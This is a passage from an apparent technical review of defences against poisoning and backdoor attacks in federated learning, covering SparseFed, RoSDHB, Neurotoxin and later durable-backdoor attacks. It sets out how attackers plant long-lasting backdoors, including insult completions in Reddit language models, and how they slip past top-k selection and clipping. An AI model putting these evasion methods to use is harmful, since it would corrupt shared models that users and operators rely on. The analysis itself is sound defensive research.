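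More generally, a shared mask increases the average squared distance between honest messages by at most a factor of d/k, so identical honest gradients produce identical messages. Each of these messages is still a poor approximation of the full gradient, but they all have the same error, which slows training without helping an attacker's message blend in. Momentum averages out this shared error over many rounds, each with a different mask.

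Choosing the mask at random also matters, because clients can no longer choose their own coordinates and nothing they send affects the mask. If the mask were instead made from the largest coordinates of the last global update, an attacker could get a coordinate into the next mask by making it large enough. With a random mask at 1% density, an attacker can act on a given parameter in one round out of a hundred on average, and every honest client sends a value for it in the same round.

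This does not reduce the attacker's total influence, because the server multiplies the attacker's values by 100 as well. Protection comes from comparing those values with honest ones. The attacker sees the mask before it replies, so it can still tailor its values to the selected coordinates.

The theorem assumes that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and that their gradients differ by at most ζ² + B²‖∇‖² in average squared distance, where ‖∇‖ is the length of the honest average gradient. The constant B lets disagreement grow with the gradient, but κB² must not exceed 1/7. After T rounds with step size s, the expected squared gradient is at most

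45F / (sT(1 − κB²)) + 216κζ² / (1 − κB²).

F is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The step size can be at most k / (23,200 × dH), where H bounds how fast the gradient changes. Compression therefore multiplies the first term by d/k and does not change the second. The method of Gupta and colleagues needs weaker assumptions than Byz-DASHA-PAGE and half the memory on each client, but compression weakens its guarantee more when there are many clients and few attackers.

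The constants in the bound are very large. The squared gradient at the start is at most 2HF, and the bound's first term falls below that only after about 522,000 × d/k rounds, or about ten million at 5% density. The experiments ran for 250 or 300 rounds with learning rates tuned by trial, so they support the design of the algorithm more than the bound.

In those experiments, ten honest clients trained alongside one to nine attackers, and the server used the trimmed mean. In the main results, one or three attackers tried to reverse the direction of the aggregate. At densities of 5% and 10% on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5%. When clients' data differed more, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%. On CIFAR-10 with the larger ResNet-18 network, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%, but the lowest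 density tested was 25%, so each upload was at most four times smaller.

The random mask lacks the main advantage of top-k. At 1% density it keeps 1% of an update's squared length on average, compared with about 97% for top-k on the ResNet-20 power-law curve. Clients using the random mask can leave out the positions, which shrinks the ResNet9 message with k = 50,000 from 254 kB to 200 kB, but that saving is too small to justify the loss if updates really are that concentrated.

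The theorem does not guarantee a saving in total traffic either, because the number of rounds can grow by the same factor, d/k, by which each message shrinks. RoSDHB did better in practice. Lower densities took more rounds, but the smaller messages sometimes fully offset the extra rounds. Gupta and colleagues compared it only with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which also sent random coordinates, so its accuracy per byte under attack has not been measured against that of top-k. They mention masks that adapt during training as future work.

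### The error that remains when clients' data differ

All the bounds that allow clients to hold different data include an error floor, and no algorithm can avoid one entirely. Suppose each client has a quadratic loss in a single parameter, minimized at 0 for nine clients and at 10 for a tenth. If all ten are honest, the best shared value is 1. If the tenth is malicious, the best value is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its choice will be at least 0.5 away from the best value in one of them, however long it trains and however large the messages are.

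The known lower bound on the squared gradient is of order (a/n)ζ², so it grows in proportion to the malicious share of clients, a/n, and to the disagreement among honest clients, ζ². The table lists the proved floors with B = 0. The entries for BROADCAST and Byz-EF21 omit constants and come from the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Floor on the squared gradient | Does compression raise it? |
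|---|---|---|
| BROADCAST | κζ² × d/k for random coordinates | Yes |
| Byz-EF21 | (κ + √κ)ζ² | No |
| Compressed momentum filtering | 18κζ² | No |
| Byz-DM21 | 32κζ² | No |
| RoSDHB | 216κζ² | No |

In the newer theorems, compression slows convergence but does not raise the error floor. This guarantee is the main achievement of this work, since naively combining compression with a robust rule does not provide it.

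The floor can still be too high to be useful. If there are 99 honest clients, whose gradients have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another, and one attacker, then κζ² equals the squared length of the honest average gradient. Even with a constant of 1 instead of 18 or 216, the theorem would guarantee no progress. Clients with five pictures of a single class differ from one another slightly less than this, but much more than the clients in these experiments.

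These theorems mainly address untargeted attacks. A small gradient is only weak evidence that a targeted attack has failed, because a model with a backdoor can also have a small gradient if honest data never contain the attacker's chosen inputs.

### Adding differential privacy

Noise added for privacy causes the same difficulty as compression noise. Under local differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its message so that even the server cannot easily tell whether a particular record was in the client's data. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a robust aggregation rule. Clients clip the change in their momentum instead of sparsifying it, and the proof treats clipping as a form of compression. The server smooths the noisy messages with a second momentum before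 applying the robust rule.

Their bound on the squared gradient grows with a quantity that, apart from constants, is

√d / (ε√G) + √(a/n) × √d / ε + √(a/n),

where G is the number of honest clients and ε is now the privacy budget, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. The first term is the cost of privacy, the last is the cost of attackers, and the middle one is an extra penalty for handling both. Adding honest clients shrinks the first term because their noise averages out, but it does not shrink the middle one if the malicious share stays the same. With 1% malicious clients and 100,000 honest ones, the middle term is about 32 times the first. Islamov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 20 honest clients, where it matched or beat two rival methods.

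### What the theorems assume about participation

In all these algorithms, every client takes part in every round. If the server samples clients, attackers can form a majority by chance. For example, if 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 50 clients a round, attackers will make up at least half of the sample in about five rounds out of 2,000. The theorems assume that this never happens. Islamov and colleagues cite 2024 work by Malinovsky and others that extends robust training to partial participation.

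The methods from Byz-EF21 onwards also need a separate record for each client. RoSDHB saves memory on the phone by keeping the momentum on the server, but ten million momentum vectors for the ResNet9 would need 263 terabytes. They would also be of little use, because a phone that takes part once provides only one masked gradient to average. Byz-EF21 and Byz-DM21 start with an uncompressed gradient from every client, so compression would not reduce the upload for a phone that never returned.

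Like other robust rules, these methods do not work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server would receive only a sum, even though a shared random mask makes the clients' positions match. The theorems also allow only one gradient per client in each round, and Gupta and colleagues leave the case of several local steps to future work.

Ten hospitals that take part in every round could meet most of these conditions, and their momentum vectors would need only 263 MB on the server.

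## Simulated attacks when the server selects the coordinates

The proved limit on the attacker is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for SparseFed comes from simulated attacks. Panda and colleagues tested it on four image datasets and one collection of Reddit posts. In their best-known CIFAR-10 result, attackers made the model give all of the wrong answers they wanted when clipping was the only defence, but only 4.6% of them when the server used SparseFed. Selecting coordinates added protection in these tests, but it reduced accuracy more than the paper's summary suggests.

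### The algorithm and the simulated clients

Each round of SparseFed has six steps.

1. The server draws a random group of clients, which download the model.
2. Each client makes one pass over its own data and clips its update to length L, usually 5.
3. The server averages the clipped updates to get u.
4. It updates a momentum vector: R = 0.9R + u.
5. It adds the momentum to the error memory: W = W + R.
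6. It applies the k largest coordinates of W, multiplied by the learning rate, and sets those coordinates to zero in both W and R.

The pseudocode in the main text adds u instead of R at the fifth step, so the momentum never reaches the model. The appendix version adds R. The experiments probably used that version, because the paper describes momentum as necessary for convergence.

The model for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes) was a ResNet9. Each round had 100 clients, each with five pictures of a single class, and 2% of all clients were malicious. The paper's summary of the set-up gives 100,000 clients, but the appendix gives 10,000. Only 10,000 fits CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, or five per client. With that many clients, each would take part about 24 times over 2,400 rounds, much more often than a phone would.

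The FEMNIST simulation was closer to cross-device training. Panda and colleagues divided the images from 3,550 writers among 35,000 clients, about 20 images each, and used every client once, 35 per round. One thousand clients were malicious, so a round had one attacker on average. The model was a ResNet101 with 40 million parameters.

A smaller cross-silo simulation had 1,000 clients, each holding 50 randomly assigned pictures. Ten clients took part in each round, and about one round in ten included an attacker. A suitable k blocked the attack in this simulation too.

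The main comparisons used one local pass per round. On CIFAR-10 without attackers, two passes lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 89.6%, and five passes lowered it to 10%, no better than guessing. Deployed systems usually take several local steps, and these results don't show how well the defence works in that case.

### How the attackers built their updates

In the main targeted attack, the attackers took 500 test pictures and gave each a random wrong label. They started from the current global model and trained it on batches of these pictures, usually for several passes. After each step, they rescaled the total change to the maximum length that clipping allows. All attackers in a round then sent the same update.

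With no defense in place and only ten attackers among 10,000 clients, the final model mislabeled about 487 of the 500 pictures, while its overall test accuracy was still 83%. The attackers had no more training data than other clients, but they could choose their updates freely.

On FEMNIST, the attackers instead used the backdoor that turns 7s into 1s. There were about 3,000 sevens in the validation data.

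An attack accuracy slightly above zero does not prove that an attack had any effect, because a model trained without attackers also makes mistakes. The attackers picked each label at random from the nine wrong classes, so if a ten-class model gets 20% of pictures wrong, it gives the attackers' label by chance for about 20 / 9 = 2.2% of all pictures. A model that guesses at random does so for 10%.

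### The main results

The table gives attack accuracy and the ℓ1 distance, in thousands, between the attacked model and a model trained without attackers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Distance, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | Training failed | 64 | 41 |
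| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | Training failed | 68 | 39 |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% | 31 | 16 |

The Fashion-MNIST result is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. On CIFAR-10, the attackers succeeded on 23 pictures (4.6%), roughly twice the number expected from ordinary mistakes. The defence was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where they succeeded on 115 pictures. Even if the model got every picture wrong, ordinary mistakes spread across the 99 wrong classes would account for only about five of these.

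The FEMNIST figure of 2.86% is less certain, because a separate table lists 1.95% for the same backdoor. The 2.86% also equals the share of malicious clients (1,000 of 35,000), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The separate table also lists 6.72% for a backdoor that turns 4s into 9s. All three figures are far below the 100% that both backdoors reached against clipping alone.

The distances are weaker evidence. SparseFed roughly halved them, but changing fewer parameters gives two models less opportunity to differ, with or without an attack. The distances also don't track the attackers' success very well. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan's model ended further from the clean one than trimmed mean's did, although it predicted fewer of the attackers' labels.

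### Why the other defences failed

Clipping limits what an attacker can do in one round, but about two attackers took part in each of the 2,400 rounds. They also gained an advantage late in training, when the falling learning rate had shrunk honest updates far below the clipping limit.

Panda and colleagues removed this advantage in a variant where clients clip their raw gradients and the server applies the learning rate afterwards. With 200 attackers among 10,000 clients, attack accuracy was 66.0% with clipping alone and 5.6% with SparseFed. This comparison is a fairer estimate of the benefit of selection, though a slightly modified attack reached 100% accuracy against clipping alone.

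Most coordinates of the malicious updates were close to zero, so trimmed mean did not discard them. When clients hold different data, even a malicious value far from zero can fall within the range of honest values. For example, four honest clients might send −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for one coordinate while the attacker sends 0.3. With f = 1, trimmed mean discards the lowest and highest values, −0.4 and 0.5, and keeps the attacker's value.

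Bulyan did much worse when the attackers colluded, because their updates were identical. In a test with 100 attackers who acted separately, attack accuracy was 10.0% with clipping and 38.6% without it.

The number of attackers also varies from round to round. If the server draws 100 clients and 2% of the population is malicious, about a third of rounds will contain three or more attackers. If the operator sets f to the average of 2, trimmed mean and Bulyan will face more attackers than f in those rounds. A larger f discards more information from honest clients, and Bulyan's accuracy without attackers fell from 80.4% at f = 2 to 23.5% at f = 10.

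Models trained with Krum or the coordinate-wise median never learned the CIFAR-10 task, even without attackers. Adding random noise to the clipped updates blocked most of the attack but reduced test accuracy by about 20 points, and the noise was still too weak to give any formal privacy guarantee.

### Which part of SparseFed stops the attack

When the server selects the coordinates, the defense still depends on clipping the clients' updates. In a test with 100 attackers, SparseFed blocked the attack with a clipping limit of 3, but without a limit the model learned all of the attackers' wrong labels.

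Panda and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which coordinates the server will select. The attacker sets all other coordinates to zero and puts the full permitted length of its update into the selected ones. This attack did only negligibly better than the ordinary one, and test accuracy was about 77% in both cases. The coordinates that honest clients change most were evidently of little use for planting these particular wrong labels.

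However, an informed attacker could target coordinates just below the selection threshold, or build up a few chosen coordinates in the error memory over many rounds. The ordinary attackers were present throughout, so their contributions did accumulate in the memory, but nobody optimised the attack for this. At k = 1,000, the server makes at most 2.4 million changes to individual coordinates in the whole run, on a model with 6.57 million parameters. Much of the poison in the memory may therefore not have been applied to the model by the time training ended.

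The version built on FetchSGD, which selects from sketches instead of full updates, gave similar protection. Panda and colleagues measured protection with a score called the outsized impact factor. It equals 1 when the attackers change the model's answers on a share of the dataset equal to their share of the clients. Among attacks that lowered test accuracy by less than about five points, the highest score was 0.5 against clipping alone and 0.05 against SparseFed with k = 50,000. With 100 attackers among 10,000 clients, those scores correspond to changed answers on 250 and 25 of the 500 pictures.

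Momentum makes the effect of k harder to interpret. If k equals d, the server resets all of the momentum every round. In one comparison, that setting gave the strongest protection of any defence, but test accuracy was only 44%. If k is very small, the server updates too few parameters for the model to learn anything, including the attacker's labels.

A low attack accuracy can be misleading if the model also performs poorly on the honest task. With clipping but no selection, switching off momentum reduced attack accuracy from 66.0% to 4.6%, the same as SparseFed's main CIFAR-10 result. But test accuracy fell to 53.1%, and a model that makes so many mistakes would give the attackers' labels about 5% of the time by accident. SparseFed's result is much better because its model still learned the honest task.

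The published experiments do not include a control in which the server applies k random coordinates each round instead of the k largest. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the protection comes from choosing large coordinates and how much comes from changing fewer parameters.

### What selection costs in accuracy

The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy without attackers.

| Defence | Density | Test accuracy |
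|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.0% |
| Clipping alone | 100% | 88.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 50,000 | 0.76% | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 5,000 | 0.076% | 83.2% |
| SparseFed, k = 1,000 | 0.015% | 79.8% |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 100% | 80.8% |
| Bulyan, f = 2 | 100% | 80.4% |
| Clipping with added noise | 100% | 70.5% |
| Krum or median | 100% | 10.0% |

Panda and colleagues state that SparseFed lowers test accuracy by no more than 1%. On CIFAR-10, this is true only at k = 50,000 and only compared with clipping alone. They cite the main attack table as support, but it contains no test accuracies.

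The choice of k matters for interpreting the attack results. In the main text, k is 1,000 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, but the appendix lists 5,000 for most experiments on these datasets. Both values are smaller than the 50,000 that kept accuracy within a percentage point of the accuracy with clipping.

The appendix adds to the uncertainty by reporting SparseFed's attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 attackers as 25.6%, not 4.6%. The higher figure is probably for k = 5,000. The same table reports a loss of 6.61 points in test accuracy. Subtracting this from the 83.18% that k = 5,000 reached without attackers gives 76.57%, which is exactly the accuracy reported in the test with the informed attacker.

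A smaller k cannot be the whole reason for the drop from 25.6% to 4.6%, because the other defences, which don't use k, also did better in the main table. Trimmed mean went from 100% to 44.6%, and Bulyan from 92.6% to 36.2%. A more likely cause is the clipping limit that rises and falls with the learning rate. In a separate test, this limit lowered the figures for trimmed mean and Bulyan from 100% to 81.4% and 81.8%. These match the CIFAR-100 column of the main table, although the test's caption says CIFAR-10.

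The main results therefore probably combine a moving limit with a k of 1,000 or 5,000. On CIFAR-10, those settings lower accuracy by about 7 to 10 points compared with no defence, or 5 to 8 compared with clipping alone. The caption gives only the number 5 as the limit for clipping alone. If that baseline did not have the moving limit, the benefit of selection is smaller than it appears in the main table.

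An attack can also lower test accuracy when the model does not learn most of the attackers' wrong labels. In the test with 25.6% attack accuracy, SparseFed's model lost almost as much test accuracy as the model with clipping alone, which lost 7.1 points. Test accuracy excludes the attackers' 500 pictures, so the loss reflects damage to the rest of the task.

Setting k = 50,000 and clipping raw gradients seems to give the best combination of accuracy and protection. With 100 attackers in the FetchSGD comparison, these settings let through about one in twenty of the attackers' labels. However, the 87.0% accuracy for k = 50,000 comes from a different experiment, so it is uncertain whether one system would achieve both this accuracy and this protection.

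### How to choose k

Panda and colleagues propose choosing k before training. The operator computes several sample gradients and sets a limit on the sum of the absolute values that selection leaves out. The operator first tries k = d/r, where r is the number of rounds in one pass over the data, and then increases k by d/r until the sum is within the limit.

For FEMNIST, one pass takes 1,000 rounds and the model has 40 million parameters, so k starts at 40,000. The main text reports this value, although the appendix appears to give 400,000. For CIFAR-10, one pass takes 100 rounds and k starts at 65,686. The procedure never reduces k, so it cannot have produced the 1,000 or 5,000 used in the experiments. Those values must have come from the appendix's other method, trying seven settings between 1,000 and 400,000.

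The loss limit is also hard to set, because small coordinates make up much of the absolute sum. On the ResNet-20 power-law curve, keeping half of the absolute sum would take about 10% of the coordinates, or about 650,000 for the ResNet9. That is 13 times the largest k in the accuracy table, and training with that k lost only one point of accuracy compared with clipping.

The procedure does not measure protection against attacks, so the operator has to simulate them separately. A k that keeps most of the honest update may also let through most of the attack. It would be safer to test each task, because attack accuracy was ten times higher on CIFAR-100 than on Fashion-MNIST with the same network, although Panda and colleagues expect one value of k to work across datasets in that case.

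### Untargeted and one-off attacks

Panda and colleagues also tried to disrupt training on Fashion-MNIST by sending arbitrary updates of the maximum permitted length. Test error was 20% with SparseFed and 90%, the error rate of random guessing, with trimmed mean or Bulyan. Training with Krum or the median did not converge. The comparison does not include clipping alone, so it cannot show whether selection helped. With clipping alone, two attackers among 100 clients may do little damage if their arbitrary updates don't push the model in a consistent direction.

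In the Reddit test, the attacker took part once, near the end of training, and used model replacement. The backdoor made a language model finish a sentence about people in Athens with an insult. With a clipping limit of 3, the backdoor took hold slightly faster under SparseFed than under clipping alone, but training by honest clients then removed it considerably faster. Panda and colleagues had not tuned k for this network, and they left to later work a detailed study of how long such backdoors last.

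### Independent tests

The clearest independent test gave a very different result. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* compared SparseFed with plain averaging under eight untargeted attacks, with 25% of clients malicious. The CIFAR-10 experiments had 100 clients, 25 of which took part in each round. The table gives the average test accuracy over the eight attacks. Results for three of the datasets come from the paper's supplement.

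| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, attacked | SparseFed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| FEMNIST | 84.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Shakespeare | 63.7% | 50.4% | 50.7% |

SparseFed gave essentially no protection. On FEMNIST, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 7.4% even when only 5% of clients were malicious. According to the paper, this is because SparseFed has only a limited ability to remove malicious parameters.

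Another possible explanation is that the settings made both parts of the defence almost inactive. SparseFed lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points in its original CIFAR-10 tests, but here, without attackers, it came within 0.05 points of plain averaging on every dataset. These runs may therefore have used a very large k, a very loose clipping limit, or both. The experimental settings don't give either value for SparseFed.

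The results of one of the simpler attacks support this reading. Malicious clients sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. On an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18, such an update has a length of about 1,660, so clipping it to a length of 5 would make it more than 300 times shorter. That should have removed most of the damage, yet CIFAR-10 accuracy was 43.9% with SparseFed and 44.3% with plain averaging.

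The strongest attack on FEMNIST also needs very long updates. The attackers split into two groups. The first group sends a slightly distorted version of the honest average, and the second sends whatever makes the average of all updates equal to that distorted version. With five attackers among 100 clients, each update from the second group has to be about 16 standard deviations from the honest average in every coordinate. A limit on update length close to the length of honest updates would make such updates impossible.

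These results are therefore poor evidence about a well-tuned SparseFed. They show that an operator can install the defence without benefit, and that unchanged accuracy without attackers may be a sign that the defence is having no effect. The share of malicious clients was also more than twelve times that in the original CIFAR-10 tests, so even a well-tuned version might have performed poorly.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of testing a new defence in isolation against a few attacks. It provides a shared benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, chosen mostly from highly cited work. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for backdoor attacks. Its main comparisons cover 13 defences, including clipping and several rival methods, but not SparseFed.

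In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious and tried to make the model give a chosen answer whenever an image contained a small visual pattern. The first column of results gives the attack's success rate at the end of 300 rounds in which attackers took part whenever the server drew them. The second column gives the success rate for a single round in which all the attackers sent greatly enlarged updates.

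| Defence | Repeated attack | One-off enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Clipping stopped the one-off attack but barely weakened the repeated one, which agrees with Panda and colleagues' finding that clipping is not enough on its own against repeated attacks. Krum did well against repeated attacks, whereas in Panda and colleagues' simulation it failed to learn anything. Each client in BackFed could hold up to 500 pictures from several classes, so a single client's update was much more useful than in that simulation. The ranking of defences therefore depends on how much data each client has.

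The *BackFed* conference abstract reports that errors in the official code of several attacks made them look more successful than they were. For example, one program let poisoned pictures contain pixel values that no real picture could have, and the attack became much weaker once this error was fixed.

Attackers can also optimise the visual pattern, which the SparseFed experiments do not test. One such attack reached a 100% success rate against clipping, trimmed mean, the median and Krum on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues found that its pattern fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers sent any poisoned update. No method of selecting or filtering updates can prevent that part of the attack, because it exploits weaknesses that the model learned from honest data.

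## Simulated attacks on rarely updated coordinates

Top-k selection reduces communication because honest clients change a few coordinates a lot and the rest very little. An attacker can exploit this by changing parameters that honest clients rarely update. Such changes may stay in the model for a long time because nobody overwrites them. The 2022 paper *Neurotoxin* presented an attack based on this idea. In the designers' own test, SparseFed only weakened the attack, though it should have stopped it, since the server applies only the largest coordinates and the attacker avoids those.

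### Making a backdoor last

An ordinary backdoor fades once the attacker stops taking part, because honest clients gradually reverse the attacker's changes to parameters that affect the model's performance on their own data. Neurotoxin is designed to avoid those parameters. The attacker finds the coordinates of the global model that changed most in the previous round, assumes that honest clients will keep updating them, and builds the backdoor by changing only the others.

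The researchers tried this on four language tasks and six image tasks, with 1,000 to 8,000 simulated clients. In most runs, ten clients took part in each round, and one of them was malicious for as long as the attack lasted. The server always clipped updates, using the smallest limit that did not harm ordinary training. After 40 to 250 rounds the attacker left, and training continued with honest clients only. The researchers then counted the rounds until attack accuracy fell below 50%, which they call the backdoor's lifespan. (They used a higher threshold for tasks with only two possible answers.)

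In the Reddit task, the model predicts the next word of a post, and the backdoor makes it complete certain phrases with an insult. The LSTM in the table is an older type of neural network for language.

| Task | Rounds of attack | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, LSTM, first set of phrases | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Reddit, LSTM, third set of phrases | 100 | 159 | 173 |
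| Reddit, LSTM, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

*Neurotoxin* reports that the attack makes backdoors last two to five times as long in most cases. The gain was largest where the ordinary backdoor faded quickly. It was small on film reviews and on Reddit with GPT-2, where ordinary backdoors already lasted a long time. The paper suggests that backdoors are generally harder to erase from large networks. If so, avoiding frequently updated coordinates may matter less for large language models than it did for the LSTM.

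The attack works better when the attacker avoids only a small share of coordinates. For the first set of Reddit phrases, with 80 rounds of attack, avoiding the top 5% of coordinates raised the backdoor's lifespan from 44 rounds to 197, but avoiding the top 45% cut it to 6. With so many coordinates excluded, a strong backdoor is hard to build.

The attack schedule favours the attacker. Only 40 of the 22,000 updates that the server receives in a long run are malicious, but they arrive in 40 consecutive rounds. If the server drew ten clients at random each round, about a third of all clients would have to be malicious for an even chance that each of those 40 rounds included at least one. The run with 100 clients per round is more realistic, but about 5% of clients would still have to be malicious for the same chance over its 150 rounds. When the attacker took part in only every second round,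 the lifespan for one set of phrases fell from 70 rounds to 51.

### Why SparseFed did not fully stop it

Ashwinee Panda and Prateek Mittal co-wrote both *SparseFed* and the later *Neurotoxin*, which describes the SparseFed defence as almost made to counter the Neurotoxin attack. On the Reddit dataset, SparseFed reduced the attack "but not entirely", and the backdoor still lasted longer than an ordinary one. *Neurotoxin* shows this result in a single graph and doesn't list the lifespans or the value of k.

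SparseFed usually applies less than 1% of coordinates, so an attacker that avoided the top 1% would have avoided every coordinate the server applied, if it predicted the honest clients' largest coordinates correctly. Avoiding too few coordinates would be a more plausible explanation if the server applied the top 10%, because many of the attacker's coordinates could then get through.

Under SparseFed, though, the attacker's prediction may be poor because the server changes only k parameters per round. The attacker sees no change in the others and cannot rank them. With k = 5,000 on the ResNet9, an attacker who wants to avoid the top 1% of coordinates, or 65,686, can identify only 5,000 of them. The server has also just emptied its error memory for those 5,000, which may make some of them less likely to be selected next. By avoiding them, the attacker could push coordinates that are already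 close to selection.

The server also selects from an average that includes the attacker's update. During the Neurotoxin attack, 10% of clients were malicious, compared with 2% in SparseFed's CIFAR-10 tests, so the attacker's part of the average can be five times as long at the same clipping limit. The one-round limit grows with the square of that length, so the attacker could force up to 25 times as many unused coordinates into the model at a given selection threshold.

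Error memory could let in the rest of the poison later. It postpones a steady attack without removing it, as in the three-round example of postponed poison, and here the attacker took part in at least 40 rounds in a row. If some poison is still in the memory when the attacker leaves, the server could apply it during the rounds used to measure the backdoor's lifespan, which might make the backdoor last longer. In the one-off Reddit attack by Panda and colleagues, however, honest training removed the backdoor faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone.

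Neither paper tests these explanations separately. Researchers could do so by switching off the error memory, varying k and the number of attackers, and recording which of the attackers' coordinates the server applies. SparseFed's informed attacker did the opposite of Neurotoxin and put its whole update into the coordinates that the server would select, so that attacker's failure is weak evidence about an attacker who avoids them.

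### Later attacks on server-side selection

*FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Neurotoxin test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Two of the 2,000 clients were malicious, and each attacked round included one of them among its ten clients. Under SparseFed, Neurotoxin's attack accuracy fluctuated between 22% and 36%, while the other older attacks failed. This agrees with the earlier finding that SparseFed reduces the attack but does not stop it.

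Qiao and colleagues describe SparseFed as clipping, averaging and top-k selection, without mentioning error memory. If their code also omitted it, malicious updates stored in that memory and applied later cannot explain their result. The attacker's large share of the average would then be a more likely cause.

FTA, the attack Qiao and colleagues designed, reached a 90% success rate by round 150. It trains a second network to add a faint pattern, different for each picture, so that the model processes the altered picture much like an honest picture of the class the attacker wants. Qiao and colleagues argue that the backdoor can then use the same coordinates as honest training, so top-k selection does not filter it out. They showed that the malicious updates resemble honest ones overall, but did not check which coordinates the server applied. Their explanation is plausible, but poisoned updates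 may not account for all of the 90%. In the BackFed benchmark, an optimised pattern could fool a model before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates.

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) reports an even more successful attack against SparseFed. The attack reverses the signs of a small share of the weights, chosen for their low importance to the honest task, and optimises the visual pattern that triggers the backdoor. When 4 of 20 clients were malicious, attack accuracy under SparseFed after 100 rounds was 99.75% on CIFAR-10 and 82.77% on Tiny-ImageNet.

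Fang and Chen suggest that selection failed because malicious changes can be large. Reversing the sign of a weight of 0.05 changes it by 0.1, which can be large enough for the server to select, however little honest clients change that weight. They did not test this explanation either.

The conditions were also much harder for the defence than in SparseFed's original tests. The share of malicious clients was ten times as high as in the original CIFAR-10 test, and on Tiny-ImageNet the server applied updates to 400,000 coordinates, or about 3.5% of the network. Fang and Chen report k but no clipping limit, and top-k selection offers little protection without clipping. The Tiny-ImageNet model also still classified only 11.1% of ordinary pictures correctly.

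### Attacks that concentrate on sensitive weights

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, present an untargeted attack on weights that are important to the model's output, which are not necessarily the ones that honest clients rarely update. They find the weights where a disturbance does the most damage by using a network pruning method that normally identifies weights a network can do without.

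The attack makes larger changes to the few sensitive weights and small changes elsewhere. The small changes are in a consistent direction, so they add up over many rounds. The combination is meant to evade both coordinate-wise rules such as the trimmed mean and distance-based rules such as Krum.

Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack against eight defences, including Krum, Bulyan, the median, the trimmed mean and a form of clipping. The attack reduced test accuracy by up to 55% when clients had similar data, and could make training diverge when their data differed. The main version assumes that attackers can accurately predict honest clients' gradients, but attackers who used only their own data did about as well.

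None of the eight defences applies only the top k coordinates of the average. Testing one that does would be informative, because both parts of the attack might get through. An attacker who concentrates the permitted update length on a few weights is more likely to reach the selection threshold, and error memory would accumulate the small, steady changes. Clipping would still limit both parts, and the attack might need a longer update than a well-chosen limit allows.

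### Backdoors that last longer than Neurotoxin's

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 keep a backdoor in the model for hundreds of rounds. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients could take part during a window of 100 rounds, and attack accuracy then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. Like FTA, this attack makes the network represent altered inputs much as it represents unaltered examples of the target class. Honest training is therefore less likely to undo the backdoor, even if the backdoor uses frequently updated coordinates.

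*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares another optimised pattern with Neurotoxin on a server using FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates, clips the rest and adds noise. After the attackers left at round 400, the new backdoor's accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained high, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. In *DOPA* (2025), a single malicious client's attack stayed close to 100% accuracy for 2,000 rounds under some defences and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

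Evidence on attackers who take part only occasionally is mixed. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), continuous attacks reached a higher average peak accuracy than occasional ones, 77.1% against 56.7% with plain averaging. But in one setting, backdoor accuracy took 250 rounds to settle below 25% after the occasional attack, compared with 53 after the continuous one. In the Neurotoxin experiments, by contrast, taking part every second round shortened the backdoor's lifespan. The difference matters for training on phones, because an attacker with few devices can take part only occasionally.

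These lifespans come from tests with plain averaging or with defences such as FLAME and the trimmed mean, which do not use top-k selection. They are not evidence of how long the same backdoors would last under SparseFed.

### Defences against durable backdoors

*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that rarely updated coordinates help an attacker. With one malicious client among ten per round, an attack that avoided 10% of the coordinates reached 66.4% accuracy after 80 rounds, more than twice that of the ordinary attack. In this experiment, avoiding those coordinates also helped to plant the backdoor, whereas *Neurotoxin* reports that it slows planting.

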